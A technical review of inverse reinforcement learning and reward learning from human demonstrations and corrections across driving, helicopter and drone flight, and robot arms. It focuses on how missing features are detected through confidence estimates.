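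A model can also fit poorly when no feature is missing, because drivers weigh the same features differently. If half the drivers in a dataset care mainly about speed and half about comfort, a single set of weights describes an average driver who may not exist. *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020) replaces the single cost function with a distribution over many. It reports that the distribution better captured the variety of drivers' behaviour in tests on synthetic data and real human driving. The driving styles it found also matched those that people recognised in a user study.

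In *Bilevel Inverse Optimal Control for Lane-Change Costs in Automated Driving*, Greiser, Rathgeber and colleagues (2026) compared different structures for quadratic costs learned from a large set of real lane changes. They found that the number of adjustable terms and the choice of reference for the road's curvature both affected how accurately the learned cost reconstructed the manoeuvres. Costs with variable weights set by a neural network reconstructed them even more accurately.

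Varying a weight can amount to adding a feature. Suppose the weight on the squared sideways error e² rises with speed v. Then

(a + bv)e² = ae² + b(ve²)

The right-hand side is a weighted sum with fixed weights a and b, and its second feature is ve². If varying weights predict new drives better, the original feature list was probably missing a combination of this kind. A closer match to the drives used for fitting is weaker evidence, because a more flexible cost function can nearly always achieve one.

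*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) is more sceptical, arguing that older methods often fail to imitate experts because they restrict the cost function, typically to a weighted sum of hand-written terms. The evidence from driving supports a milder claim, that short lists of features predict a good deal of ordinary driving but researchers who extend them keep finding improvements.

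### Ordinary drives and rare ones

Testing on held-out drives helps detect a model that has only memorised its training data. It is much weaker evidence that the features capture what drivers want in an emergency, because the held-out drives usually come from the same ordinary traffic as the training drives.

Suppose that 995 of every 1,000 recorded choices are routine and 5 involve an ambulance approaching from behind. Model A has no feature for ambulances, and it assigns the driver's actual choice a probability of 91% in routine traffic and 10% when there is an ambulance. Model B has the feature and assigns the actual choice 90% in both cases. The standard score is the average logarithm of these probabilities, where higher is better. Both scores round to −0.1054, with Model A very slightly ahead. Model A's one-point advantage in the 995 routine choices offsets its 80-point disadvantage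 in the 5 choices where the missing feature matters.

A researcher could fix this by reporting the ambulance cases separately, but only if they had thought of ambulances. A smaller dataset may contain no such cases, and then leaving the feature out would not worsen the training or test results.

The learning method can narrow the evidence further. To make the calculations manageable, *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* approximates the cost of every other path by a quadratic curve around the path the driver took. The approximation is most accurate for small variations, such as braking slightly later. It is less reliable for larger ones, such as swerving onto the hard shoulder, which a driver may need to do in an emergency.

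### When the driver takes the wheel

Drivers' interventions in partly automated cars could provide some of the missing evidence. Drivers tend to intervene when the car is about to do something they don't want, so their interventions should be concentrated in the situations that ordinary recordings cover worst.

Suppose a car uses the simulator's four hand-written features. It is in the centre of its lane, pointing straight ahead at the right speed, when the driver sees someone about to step out of a parked van. She steers a little to the left. The lane feature falls by 0.2 and the heading feature by 0.01, while speed and distance from the other moving car stay the same. Because her path is worse on two features and better on none, and weights can't be negative, no weighting rates her path above the car's. A weighting can rate the two equally only if it gives lane position and heading zero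 weight.

The usual rule for learning from corrections would change the weights anyway. With a step size of 1, it would lower the lane weight by 0.2 and the heading weight by 0.01. The car's objective would then put less weight on staying in its lane, even on an empty road, and would still not account for people beside parked vans.

Real interventions are harder to interpret, because the driver might have been avoiding a pothole or might not have trusted the car. A lack of interventions is also ambiguous, since the driver may be content or may not be watching.

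Bobu and colleagues experimented only with a robot arm, Katz and colleagues used comparisons, and both the courtesy study and Greiser and colleagues used recorded drives. None used drivers' corrections to test for misspecification.

A passenger could also describe the problem in words. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model turns a request into whole-number weights from 0 to 10 on a fixed set of cost terms. The prompt requires the model to state the intended behaviour, give a weight for every term, give some further numerical settings and explain the changes plainly. None of these four steps involves checking whether the terms can express the request. If someone asks for more room around parked vans and no term covers them, the model still has to return a full set of weights.

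## How well do chosen features capture what pilots and operators want from aircraft?

The driving studies fixed a list of features and learned the weights. In the best-known work on learning from a pilot, *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) taught a radio-controlled helicopter to fly flips, loops and whole airshows. They instead learned the path the pilot was trying to fly, and wrote by hand the penalty for straying from it.

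### Learning the path instead of the weights

For each manoeuvre, the pilot gave about ten demonstrations, and the researchers kept roughly the best five. Even an expert drifts while flipping a helicopter and varies his pace between attempts, so the researchers treated each demonstration as a noisy copy of one intended path, stretched or squeezed in time. Their algorithm lines up the demonstrations with its current estimate of the path, re-estimates the path, and repeats. It also makes the path fit a model of how the helicopter moves, because averaging several flights may produce a path that no helicopter can fly. The resulting loops were rounder and more consistent than the pilot's own, although the researchers had not specified that loops should be round.

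The researchers drew some of the pilot's other intentions from his knowledge of the manoeuvres. A good flip or roll stays in one place, and so does a "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings back and forth with its tail pointing at the ground. A good loop stays in a single vertical plane. The researchers entered each piece of advice as an extra observation of the intended path, such as "the position during a flip is this fixed point, give or take some noise". They set the amount of noise according to how far they trusted the advice, since no helicopter can flip perfectly in place. In effect, the pilot supplied both a feature and its intended value, which is possible only when an expert can put the intention into words.

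The hand-written objective penalizes squared differences between the actual and intended position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate, as well as abrupt changes in the commands. Abbeel and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of such objectives worked, probably because the helicopter could very nearly fly the learned path. If it can follow the path exactly, every difference is zero, so any positive weights make that path best, ignoring the penalty on commands. The weights matter when it can't, for example if it must be either 2 metres out of position or 20 degrees off in angle. The squared errors are 4 and 400, so with a position weight of 1, the position error has the smaller penalty if the angle weight is above 0.01, and the angle error does if it is below.

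The team already knew that a good path was hard to specify by hand. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, had used a pilot's flights to help find a cost function and a model of the helicopter. With hand-drawn target paths, the team's earlier controllers flew flips and rolls at a novice's level and repeatedly failed at the tic-toc. The learned path worked on the first attempt. During in-place rolls, the helicopter's position varied by about 2.3 metres, down from 4.6. The pilot agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations. That is only one pilot's opinion, but the system was supposed to capture his intent.

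The resulting cost function represents the pilot's intent only loosely. It favors the path he wanted in conditions like those he flew in, but it doesn't include his reasons for wanting that path. If someone parked a crane in the middle of the loop, the path through the crane would still have the lowest cost.

The team's emergency landings show that a short list of features can be good enough for one location. When a helicopter's engine fails, a skilled pilot can trade height for rotor speed and use that speed to land softly. The researchers set targets for the glide from typical values in the pilot's own glides, including a rotor speed of 1,150 revolutions per minute. For the last few metres, when the helicopter has to slow down, they penalised errors in velocity, rotation rate, altitude, orientation and rotor speed. All 25 test landings were gentle. The list left out horizontal position,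 which is harmless over an empty field, but a pilot whose engine failed above a crowd would care a great deal about where the helicopter landed.

### A pilot's cost as a quadratic formula

Town, Morrison and Kamalapurkar (2023), in *Pilot Performance modeling via observer-based inverse reinforcement learning*, did learn weights. They want to build an assistant that recommends routes to suit each drone pilot's skill and preferences, and they assume that the pilot minimises

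∫ (XᵀQX + UᵀRU) dt

X lists 12 numbers that describe a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors: its position, its velocity, its three angles and how fast each angle is changing. U lists the pilot's four commands, which are three velocities and a turning rate. Multiplying out the formula gives a weighted sum of squares and products of pairs of these numbers, with 78 terms from X and 10 from U. The matrices Q and R hold the weights, so they serve as θ.

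The data came from 13 flights of 200 seconds each, in which the drone flew from a random starting point to a fixed spot and hovered there. The "pilot" was a controller, not a human, and it minimised a known cost function of exactly this form, with state weights only on position and heading. The researchers specified which weights were zero, leaving seven for the learner to estimate. They also added small wobbles to the commands, because steady hovering reveals little about what a pilot wants.

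The learner reproduced the controller's responses almost perfectly, but its weights differed substantially from the true ones and changed from flight to flight, depending on its initial guess. This is another example of the non-identifiability problem. In the researchers' model, the drone's forward and sideways motions are independent. Suppose the cost is aF + bS, where F depends only on forward motion and S only on sideways motion. The best flight minimises F and S separately, so it is the same for any positive a and b. The learner therefore can't tell from any number of such flights whether the pilot minds a metre of forward error more than a metre of sideways error. An assistant would need to know this if the two competed, for example under a limit on total speed.

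Town and colleagues don't discuss what their formula cannot express, but some limits follow from the algebra. Reversing the sign of every number in X and U leaves the cost unchanged. The drone hovered 1.5 metres above the floor, and the controller's weight on squared height error was 2.84. Being 1.5 metres too high therefore adds 2.84 × 2.25, or about 6.4, to the cost. Being 1.5 metres too low adds the same amount, even though it puts the drone on the floor.

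Obstacles are a bigger problem. The state cost cannot be negative, and it quadruples when every number in X doubles, so it never falls as the drone moves straight away from the hover point. A pilot who wants to avoid a post needs a cost that is high at the post and lower just behind it, which no choice of Q provides. Yet the researchers say they built an assistant because pilots need help in windy places full of obstacles.

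The formula also makes the best commands proportional to the error, so a drone that starts twice as far away flies twice as fast. A pilot who never wants to exceed 3 metres per second, whatever the distance, doesn't fly that way.

The 13 flights could not have exposed any of these gaps, because the formula could express all of the simulated pilot's preferences. Town and colleagues accept that only experiments with human pilots can establish whether their assumptions hold for people.

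### Correcting a drone in flight

In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) tested their method in a user study with two human-robot games and in an experiment with a real quadcopter. The robot's cost function is the usual weighted sum of chosen features, plus a final term such as the squared distance from a goal. The person's corrections change only the weights.

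Most earlier methods assume that a correction of the size the person gave improves the path. That is hard to achieve when the path is nearly right. Suppose a drone is 0.2 metres too far left and the person moves it 0.5 metres to the right. It is now 0.3 metres off on the other side, so the corrected path is worse than the original. Jin and colleagues use only the direction, "right", which was correct. They require that

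−∇J(θ*) · a > 0

where a is the correction and −∇J(θ*) is the change in the commands that would reduce the person's true cost fastest. Any correction within 90 degrees of that direction qualifies, so half of all possible corrections are acceptable, however close the drone is to the right path. If people's corrections are shaky, the robot can average several before it updates the weights.

Each correction rules out some weightings, and Jin and colleagues prove that the robot's estimate converges to the true weights θ*. They report that their method succeeded more often than existing methods, and with fewer corrections, in both the user study and the flight experiment.

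The proof assumes that θ* exists, meaning that the person's cost is some weighting of the robot's features. A successful flight supports this assumption for that task, since at least one weighting produced an acceptable motion. It doesn't show that the same features would be enough for someone who also wanted the drone to stay away from a neighbour's window. A higher success rate than rival methods is mainly evidence for the learning rule, not for the features.

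### Judging how a jet handles

Fast-jet pilots can recognize good handling but can't always explain what makes it good. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) and *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) therefore propose learning a reward from experts' choices between pairs of simulated flights. The two papers report the same experiments, so they count as one piece of evidence.

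The researchers consulted aerospace engineers and settled on 30 features, including altitude, roll, g-force, thrust and the distance to another jet. In the three tasks, a simulated jet had to follow another jet along a straight line, chase one that moved erratically, or approach a runway. Formulas took the place of the human judges. The judge for the chase preferred flights with a higher total of

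−(|distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × roll + 100 if altitude is below 50)

Every quantity in the judges' formulas was on the list of 30 features or followed directly from it, but not every formula was a weighted sum of those features. The distance term contributes −15, 0 and −40 at distances of 5, 20 and 60, so 20 is best. A weight w on distance would contribute 5w, 20w and 60w, which is always highest at 5 or 60. This objective would be misspecified for a robot that could only weight its features, even though no measurement was missing.

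Bewley and colleagues avoided this by using more flexible models. One was a neural network. The other was a decision tree, which sorts each moment of a flight into a group by asking questions such as "is the altitude below 50?" and gives every moment in a group the same reward. These models can express the judges' formulas, or at least come close. The researchers then measured how well a jet flew when it optimised the learned reward. On their scale, 0 means that it did as well by the judge's formula as a jet that optimised the formula directly, and 1 means that it did no better than one flying at random. These are the medians of ten runs, each with 1,000 comparisons between 200 flights:

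| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 |

A negative number means the jet did better with the learned reward than with the judge's own formula, perhaps because the learned reward gave it more useful guidance along the way. The tree did worst at following, the only task whose formula is a plain weighted sum. This may be because a tree can only approximate a steady slope with a series of steps. Bewley and colleagues noticed that the gap between the two models shrank as the formulas became less linear, but they say confirming this would take more experiments.

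Because the tree is readable, the researchers could also check what it had learned. The best tree for the chase had 17 groups and used all four of the judge's quantities. It captured the altitude limit of 50, and the jet then broke that limit in only 8 of 500 flights. But it did not capture the ideal distance of 20. The smallest distance in any of its rules was 43.3, so its distance rules treated 5, 20 and 40 the same. It also rewarded the jet for closing in on its target, which was not part of the judge's formula. Even so, the jet scored slightly better by the judge's formula than one that optimised the formula itself.

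A learned objective can therefore be wrong about something that matters to the judge and still pass a test of performance. The list of features included distance, so the choice of features did not cause the error here. Bewley and colleagues suggest that too few of the comparisons depended on distance, which would make it an underspecified feature. If the judge had been a person, there would have been no formula to check the tree against.

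Tests like this can show whether a learner picks the right few features out of 30, and how much data it needs. Encouragingly, performance held up with a quarter of the data, and with about 20% of the judge's answers wrong. The tests can't show whether the 30 features cover what a real pilot cares about, because the judges scored flights only on those features. The researchers could make the tests more informative with a small change, removing altitude from the learner's list but leaving it in the judge's formula. The judge would still reject low flights, but the learner wouldn't have their altitude. The researchers could then measure how much worse the jet flew, and which other features the learner used in place of altitude.

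### Aircraft as a motivation

Bobu and colleagues named aircraft control as one setting for their work but did not test it, and the aircraft studies don't directly test whether the features capture what people want. The studies by Town and colleagues and by Bewley and colleagues simulated people whose wishes the features could express. The helicopter and drone experiments involved real people but did not examine whether the features were adequate. In a direct test, pilots would correct a drone whose learner lacked a feature for something they cared about, such as height above the ground, and researchers would record whether the learner changed the wrong weights.

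## Can a household robot notice that it does not understand a person?

Bobu and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2018 with a robot arm instead of a drone. People pushed an arm that had no feature for what they wanted, and the researchers recorded what it learned. They also gave the arm a way to detect the problem, and extended it to demonstrations in 2020. The arm estimates β, the rationality parameter of the noisily rational model, from what the person does. A low estimate suggests that the arm's features don't explain the person's behaviour. In the 2020 paper, the researchers call this estimate situational confidence. The idea comes from robots that predict where pedestrians will walk and rely less on their predictions when people do things that are unlikely under the model.

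### Estimating β from a demonstration

Most methods fix β before learning starts. Here the robot keeps a probability b(θ, β) for every combination of weights and β, and updates all of them after each demonstration x:

new b(θ, β) is proportional to P(x | θ, β) × old b(θ, β)

P(x | θ, β) is the probability of the demonstration under the noisily rational model. The weights still have length one, because otherwise β would have no fixed meaning.

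Each of the robot's three weights can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and scaling the combinations to length one leaves 19 different weightings. β takes nine values from 0.01 to 100, each roughly three times the one before. The robot's belief is therefore a table of 171 cells, which all start with the same probability.

To calculate how probable a demonstration was, the robot also needs to know what else the person could have done. For these alternatives, it uses 1,500 sample paths, each the best path for some random weighting of the robot's features. The researchers say they have no theoretical justification for sampling this way, but it works well in practice.

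A small example explains why a missing feature lowers β. Suppose there are only three paths, and under some weighting they cost 1, 2 and 3. The model gives each path these probabilities:

| Path the person demonstrates | β = 0.01 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 1 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Cost 2 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Cost 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

A high β best explains the person's choice if she takes the lowest-cost path, and the lowest β best explains it if she takes either of the other two. More generally, with any number of paths, a β near zero fits best whenever the demonstrated path's cost is at least the average cost of the alternatives.

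The 1,500 alternatives are all efficient according to the robot's own features. Whatever weighting the robot tries, a path that curves around someone's body usually scores poorly compared with them, so the lowest β fits best. When β is near zero, every path has a probability of about 1 in 1,500 regardless of the weights. The demonstration then gives the robot no reason to prefer one weighting to another, which is why low confidence and a flat belief over θ appear together.

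The robot can then signal that it does not understand the person when the most likely β falls below a threshold for every weighting. Bobu's team suggests setting the threshold with a few simulated demonstrations.

### Four sets of demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues tried this with 12 people, who each practised moving a seven-jointed robot arm by hand and then guided it from the upper shelf of a cupboard to just above a table. The arm held a cup of coffee, and a laptop lay along the way. The participants' instructions changed, but the robot always had the same three features: efficiency, distance to the table and closeness to the laptop.

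| Instruction | Does the robot have the feature? | Belief after one demonstration | Belief after all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | High β on the right weighting, for 10 of the 12 people | Right weighting, lower β |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low β for every weighting | The same, more strongly |
| Keep the cup away from your body, from a different starting position | No | For some paths, high β on "avoid the laptop" | Low β, slightly higher for "avoid the laptop" |
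| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear peak | Right weighting, fairly high β |

When people tried to avoid the laptop, a single good demonstration put the peak at β = 100, the top of the scale. With all 12 demonstrations, the peak fell to about 1 because two people had come too close to the laptop. β is separate from certainty about the weights, and the robot became more certain which weighting was right even as the peak fell. A β threshold based on flawless simulated demonstrations could easily be too high for real people.

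The two sets of demonstrations about avoiding people's bodies differed only in where the person started. From the new position, some people's paths happened to stay well clear of the laptop too, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they were protecting the laptop. Others took the shortest path that avoided their body and ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence was low, as it should have been. Combining all 12 lowered the confidence, but only because some people's paths avoided their body without also staying away from the laptop. If everyone in a household moved the first way, their robot would be confident in the wrong conclusion.

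Bobu's team is not very concerned about this outcome, since a robot that avoids the laptop will still do the original task well. But that holds only while the laptop stays where it is. Once someone moves it, the robot has the same problem as the arm in the earlier example, which carried the coffee past its owner's body to avoid a laptop she didn't care about.

The table feature caused a different problem. It adds up the cup's distance from the table at every moment, so the best path lowers the cup to the tabletop immediately and then moves it along the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which looked like a poor attempt at that path. The researchers' explanation was that the feature is hard to demonstrate. Another reading is that people demonstrated exactly what they meant by "close to the table" and the formula measures something else, much as the driving simulator's heading feature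 had the wrong shape. If so, the robot's fairly high confidence after 12 demonstrations is a mistake, because it would plan the abrupt descent that most of its teachers had avoided.

The researchers judged all four cases by looking at the resulting beliefs, without fixing a threshold and counting how often the flag was right. The demonstrations therefore support the claim that β tends to move in the right direction, but they don't provide an error rate.

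### How a push changes the wrong weight

A robot can process demonstrations without time pressure, but it has to interpret a push while it is moving. The ordinary learning rule does this quickly by adjusting each feature's weight according to how the push changes that feature.

The rule works well when the robot has the feature it needs. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, tested this kind of learning with people and found that the robot did its task better with less human effort. In a later paper that incorporates that work, Losey and colleagues describe a study in which ten people taught an arm to keep a cup upright, carry it lower or keep it away from a laptop. The arm already had the one feature that mattered for each task. Participants spent less time and effort on the arm that learned than on one that gave way to each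 push and then returned to its old plan (p < 0.0001).

The robot now has no feature for the cup's angle. Its arm is carrying a tilted cup, and the person twists the arm's wrist to level the cup. The twist also lowers the robot's hand a little, which reduces the table feature by 0.5. With a step size of 1, the table weight rises by 0.5. The arm replans and carries the cup closer to the table, still tilted. The person now has to correct both the tilt and the height, and lifting the arm back up changes the table weight again.

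Bobu and colleagues recorded an example in which a person's repeated attempts to keep a mug upright made the robot arm's path oscillate, and the robot learned an unintended weight for the table.

### Updating one feature at a time

Even when a robot has a complete list of features, people correcting it find it hard to change one feature without affecting another. Andrea Bajcsy and three colleagues addressed this in a 2018 paper, whose abstract appears in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), a news item from the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Their method assumes that a person means to change only one feature with each push on the robot.

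Losey and colleagues reason that if a person wanted to change only one weight, an ideal push would change the features in the same way that changing the weight would change the features of the robot's best path. The robot could calculate this pattern for each weight and pick the weight whose pattern is closest to the change it observed. Because this calculation is too slow to do during a push, they assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then finds the feature that changed most and updates only its weight. If a push changes the table feature by −0.5 and the laptop feature by 0.1, the robot adjusts only the table weight. The features need comparable scales for this to work.

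In a simulation, a person wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards herself by accident. She had to correct the robot for an average of 5.24 timesteps when it used the ordinary rule and 3.56 when it used the single-feature rule. Under the ordinary rule, the robot had learned that distance from the person mattered, and she had to correct this. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, both rules gave the same behaviour.

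Neither rule helps with the tilted cup. The table feature changed most, so the robot updates the table weight, as before. The single-feature rule doesn't allow for the possibility that the person meant none of the listed features.

### Measuring wasted effort

Estimating β gives the robot that option. In principle, it could update a joint belief over θ and β after each push, as it does for demonstrations, but this is too slow when the weights can take any value. Bobu and colleagues found a faster method based on how people use their effort.

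They assume that the person first decides what the features should be and then chooses the gentlest push that achieves this. The robot compares the actual push u with u*, the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features. Both lead to the same feature values, so they have the same cost under any weighting, and θ drops out of the calculation. What remains is effort, which the 2020 version of the model penalises by λ|u|². Apart from a constant, the approximate log-probability of the push is

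−βλ(|u|² − |u*|²) + (k/2) log β

where k is the number of separate forces in a push, here one torque for each of the arm's seven joints. The best-fitting value is the one at which the slope in β is zero:

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

Suppose λ = 1 and |u|² = 4. If the person pushes the arm almost straight down, the smallest push with the same effect on the table feature might have |u*|² = 3.5. Then β = 7/(2 × 0.5) = 7, and wanting the cup lower explains her push well. If she pushes the arm mostly sideways, away from her body, only a small part of the push affects the table feature. The smallest equivalent push might have |u*|² = 0.5, which gives β = 7/(2 × 3.5) = 1. Someone who only wanted the cup lower would have wasted most of that effort, so she probably wanted something else.

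The score depends on a push's strength as well as its direction. If the features change in proportion to the push, pushing half as hard divides both |u|² and |u*|² by four. The sideways push then scores 4 instead of 1, although the robot's features explain it no better than before.

A deliberate push can also score badly. The robot calculates a separate β for each feature because people often change several features by accident. If half of the squared effort in a diagonal push lowers the cup and the other half moves it away from the laptop, then |u*|² = 2 and β = 1.75 for each feature, so the push looks rather wasteful for both. If the robot had required u* to match both features at once, it would have found no waste.

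### Learning less from a push that doesn't fit

The robot still has to decide how much to learn at a given β. The researchers introduce a variable E, which is 1 if some weighting of the robot's features explains the push and 0 if none does. They told people what to correct, so they knew the value of E for each push, and they recorded how often each value of β occurred when E was 1 and when it was 0. Starting from even odds, the robot can use these records to calculate the probability that E = 1 for any new β.

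The new learning rule is the ordinary one with an extra factor w between 0 and 1:

new θ = old θ − α × w × (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

w = G₁ / (G₁ + G₀)

G₁ = P(E = 1 | β) × exp(−θ·ΔΦ)

G₀ = P(E = 0 | β) × (ν/π)^(k/2) × exp(−ν|ΔΦ|²)

Here ΔΦ is the change in the features. The last part of G₁ expresses the assumption that an explained push lowers the cost. The last part of G₀ treats an unexplained push as random scatter around the planned path, with ν setting how narrow the scatter is. G₁ contains the new θ, which the robot is still trying to find, so the robot has to solve the equation numerically.

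Suppose β = 1 is nine times as common among unexplained pushes as among explained ones. The robot then gives the push a 10% chance of being explained. If the remaining parts of G₁ and G₀ are equal, w is 0.1. The twist that levelled the cup still wrongly raises the table weight, but by 0.05 instead of 0.5. If the robot judges each push separately, ten similar twists would still add up to the full 0.5.

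When w is 1, the rule is the ordinary one, and the robot learns fully from everything. This also happens if the designer makes ν much too small or much too large, because G₀ then vanishes.

Ideally, the arm would repeat this process 60 times a second. Replanning takes too long for that, so the arm doesn't register further pushes until it has finished. In practice, the person feels the arm change course and lets go.

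### Tests with people

For their first experiment with pushes, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a robot arm carrying a cup. Each person used one push per run to change the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The arm learned nothing during these runs. Afterwards the researchers varied which features they gave the robot and recalculated β, so the same push could count as explained in one analysis and unexplained in another. Because the analyses used the same pushes, differences in people's strength or style can't account for the result.

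β was significantly higher for explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). The unexplained ones clustered near zero, while the explained ones had a higher average and varied widely. The unexplained pushes also changed the robot's known features by a noticeable amount, so the ordinary rule would have learned from them.

Even with a low p-value, the robot may not be able to sort individual pushes reliably. The reported figures imply that whether the feature was present explained only about 2% of the variation in β that other factors in the analysis did not (9.91/(9.91 + 521)). That may understate how well β separates the two groups, because the formula gives enormous values for nearly perfect pushes, and a few of those can account for most of the variation. But the researchers report no rate of false alarms or missed cases.

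The main user study had 12 participants, aged 18 to 30, none of whom had used the arm before. Ten had a technical background. In two of the four tasks, the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Each participant did every task with the ordinary rule and with the new one, in random order and without knowing how either worked.

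The researchers chose the correct behaviour themselves and showed it to each participant beforehand, because results based on people's own preferences would have been hard to compare. They measured regret as the difference in feature totals between the arm's actual path and the best path, rather than the difference in cost. They also measured the total distance the weights moved during learning, which is longer when the robot repeatedly reverses its estimates.

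| Measure | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with the new rule (p = 0.001) |
| Distance the weights travelled | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Shorter with the new rule (p = 0.0025) |

The new rule therefore reduced the damage when a feature was missing and did no detectable harm when the feature was present. With 12 people, a small harm could have gone unnoticed.

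In a questionnaire, participants reported less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046), agreeing less with statements such as "I had to undo corrections that I gave the robot." Their ratings of the two robots did not differ significantly on completing the task (p = 0.348) or on understanding what they wanted (p = 0.46). That makes sense because a robot with no feature for the cup's angle can't learn to hold the cup level. The new rule only stops it from learning something else.

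Part of the advantage may come from the instructions. In the tasks with a missing feature, the researchers asked participants to fix any other unwanted changes they saw. The ordinary rule produced more of these changes, so participants probably pushed the robot more often, and each push could cause another unwanted change. The instruction is realistic, because people at home would also try to fix such changes.

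The study compared the new rule only with the ordinary one, so it does not show how much of the benefit the simpler single-feature rule would have provided. A robot that ignored every push would also have learned nothing unintended in the tasks with a missing feature, but it would have failed the other two tasks.

### What should the robot do when confidence is low?

Learning less is the only response that the study tried. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the best response depends on the setting.

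A robot that works alone and is pushed only occasionally could ignore pushes it can't explain. The arm would still move when the person pushed it, but it would return to its plan when she let go. To keep the cup level, she would have to hold the arm all the way to the table, and again on the next trip.

As a compromise, the robot can keep the bent path for the rest of the current task without changing the weights. Losey and colleagues simulated a robot that did only this. With a laptop feature available, it needed more corrections than one that learned. Without the feature, bending the path would look better by comparison, since it doesn't depend on the robot knowing why the person pushed.

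Bobu and colleagues would have a robot that is working with a person stop and ask when it doesn't understand. Whether this is helpful or maddening depends on how often the robot asks when it does understand. Suppose it flags 90% of the pushes that its features can't explain and 20% of those they can. If 10 pushes in 100 concern a missing feature, the robot will ask about 9 of those and 18 of the other 90, so two thirds of its questions will be unnecessary. The robot's starting assumption of even odds would be far too high for this home, where only 10% of pushes concern a missing feature.

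A robot without a feature for the cup's angle can report that it didn't understand, but it can't ask whether the angle was the problem. The person has to explain the problem or teach the robot the feature.

Stopping without asking is simpler, though an arm that freezes with a full cup above a keyboard isn't obviously safe. Losey and colleagues list other ways engineers have made robots respond to physical contact, such as making the arm go slack or letting it move with the force. These can protect the person even if the robot hasn't understood her.

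Another possibility is to carry on, but let confidence shape the plan. The robot would choose the path x with the lowest average of

β × C(x)

over all the combinations of θ and β in its belief, where C(x) is the path's cost under θ. If two weightings are equally likely, one with β = 10 and the other with β = 0.1, the first counts for 100 times as much. The robot concentrates on the parts of the task it understands.

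Planning by confidence fails when every explanation is bad, which is the case that matters most. If β is 0.01 for every weighting, the factor is the same everywhere, and the robot makes exactly the plan it would have made with β = 100 for every weighting. The robot can use confidence to choose which explanation to favour, but it needs something like the flag to become cautious in this case.

*Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) proposes a robot that tracks how unsure it is about each weight. In the paper's example, a person pushes the arm away from a laptop that sits near a table. The robot becomes confident that it should avoid the laptop but remains unsure about the table. It can then set up situations in which a correction would show whether it should avoid the table too, or keep away from the table if no more corrections are coming.

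This is useful when the question is how much a known feature counts, but it doesn't help when a feature is missing. The formula for how much a correction will reduce the robot's uncertainty doesn't include the correction itself, so the robot can calculate the reduction before the person has made the correction. A push that makes no sense under any weighting therefore increases the robot's certainty as much as one that fits perfectly. β depends on the push, so it can reflect the difference.

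### From a cup of coffee to a household

All of these experiments involved carrying a cup, with a few features and objects in known positions. The method for demonstrations would scale poorly to more features, because the number of weightings in its grid grows quickly. If each weight can be 0, 0.5 or 1, three features give 19 distinct weightings and ten give 58,025. The researchers expect that sampling methods could replace the grid. The method for pushes scales better, because each new feature adds only one more β to calculate.

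Calibration is a more serious obstacle. The robot interprets β by comparing it with pushes whose purpose the researchers already knew, and Bobu and colleagues can't yet automate this step. The features the robot lacked in the user study were the table distance and the cup's angle, and people had corrected both in the calibration data. People at home would have wishes that no one had thought to include. Pushes expressing those wishes might be stronger, gentler or more awkward than the calibration pushes, which would make the robot's estimates less reliable in the cases where they are needed.

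In later work, *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023), a low estimate of β prompts the robot to check whether it lacks a feature or has one that doesn't work in a new setting. For example, a vase may have stood on the laptop during training. When someone moves the laptop and leaves the vase behind, the robot can't tell which object its learned feature should follow. If the robot treated every such case as a missing feature, it would keep adding features, and a longer list makes spurious explanations easier to find.

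Lourenço and colleagues reason that if β is low, the features must be at fault. Bobu and colleagues are more careful and accept that the noisily rational model may itself describe the person badly. The difference affects what the robot should do next, because new features won't fix a bad model of how people choose.

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2024) use no fixed list of features. They train neural networks to score what the person did above similar paths she didn't choose. This would make misunderstanding harder to detect by the method described here. Bobu and colleagues warn that a very flexible model can nearly always find some objective that explains a single push or demonstration, so β would stay high even when that objective was wrong. The robot would need many varied examples to find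 that no single objective explained them all.

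## Can a demonstration be shown to fit no weighting of the features?

A low β means that a person's path scored badly against the alternatives the robot happened to sample. Inverse optimal control offers a stricter test, which needs no samples and can sometimes prove that no weighting of the features makes a demonstration optimal. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011), in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, trace this line of work to a paper by the engineer Rudolf Kalman called *When is a Control System Optimal?*

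### When the gradients cancel

A feature's gradient points in the direction of change that raises the feature fastest, and its length gives the rate. If a path x has the lowest possible cost, no small change can lower it, so the weighted gradients must cancel:

θ₁∇Φ₁(x) + θ₂∇Φ₂(x) + ... = 0

The test requires nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Otherwise, setting them all to zero would satisfy the equation for any path.

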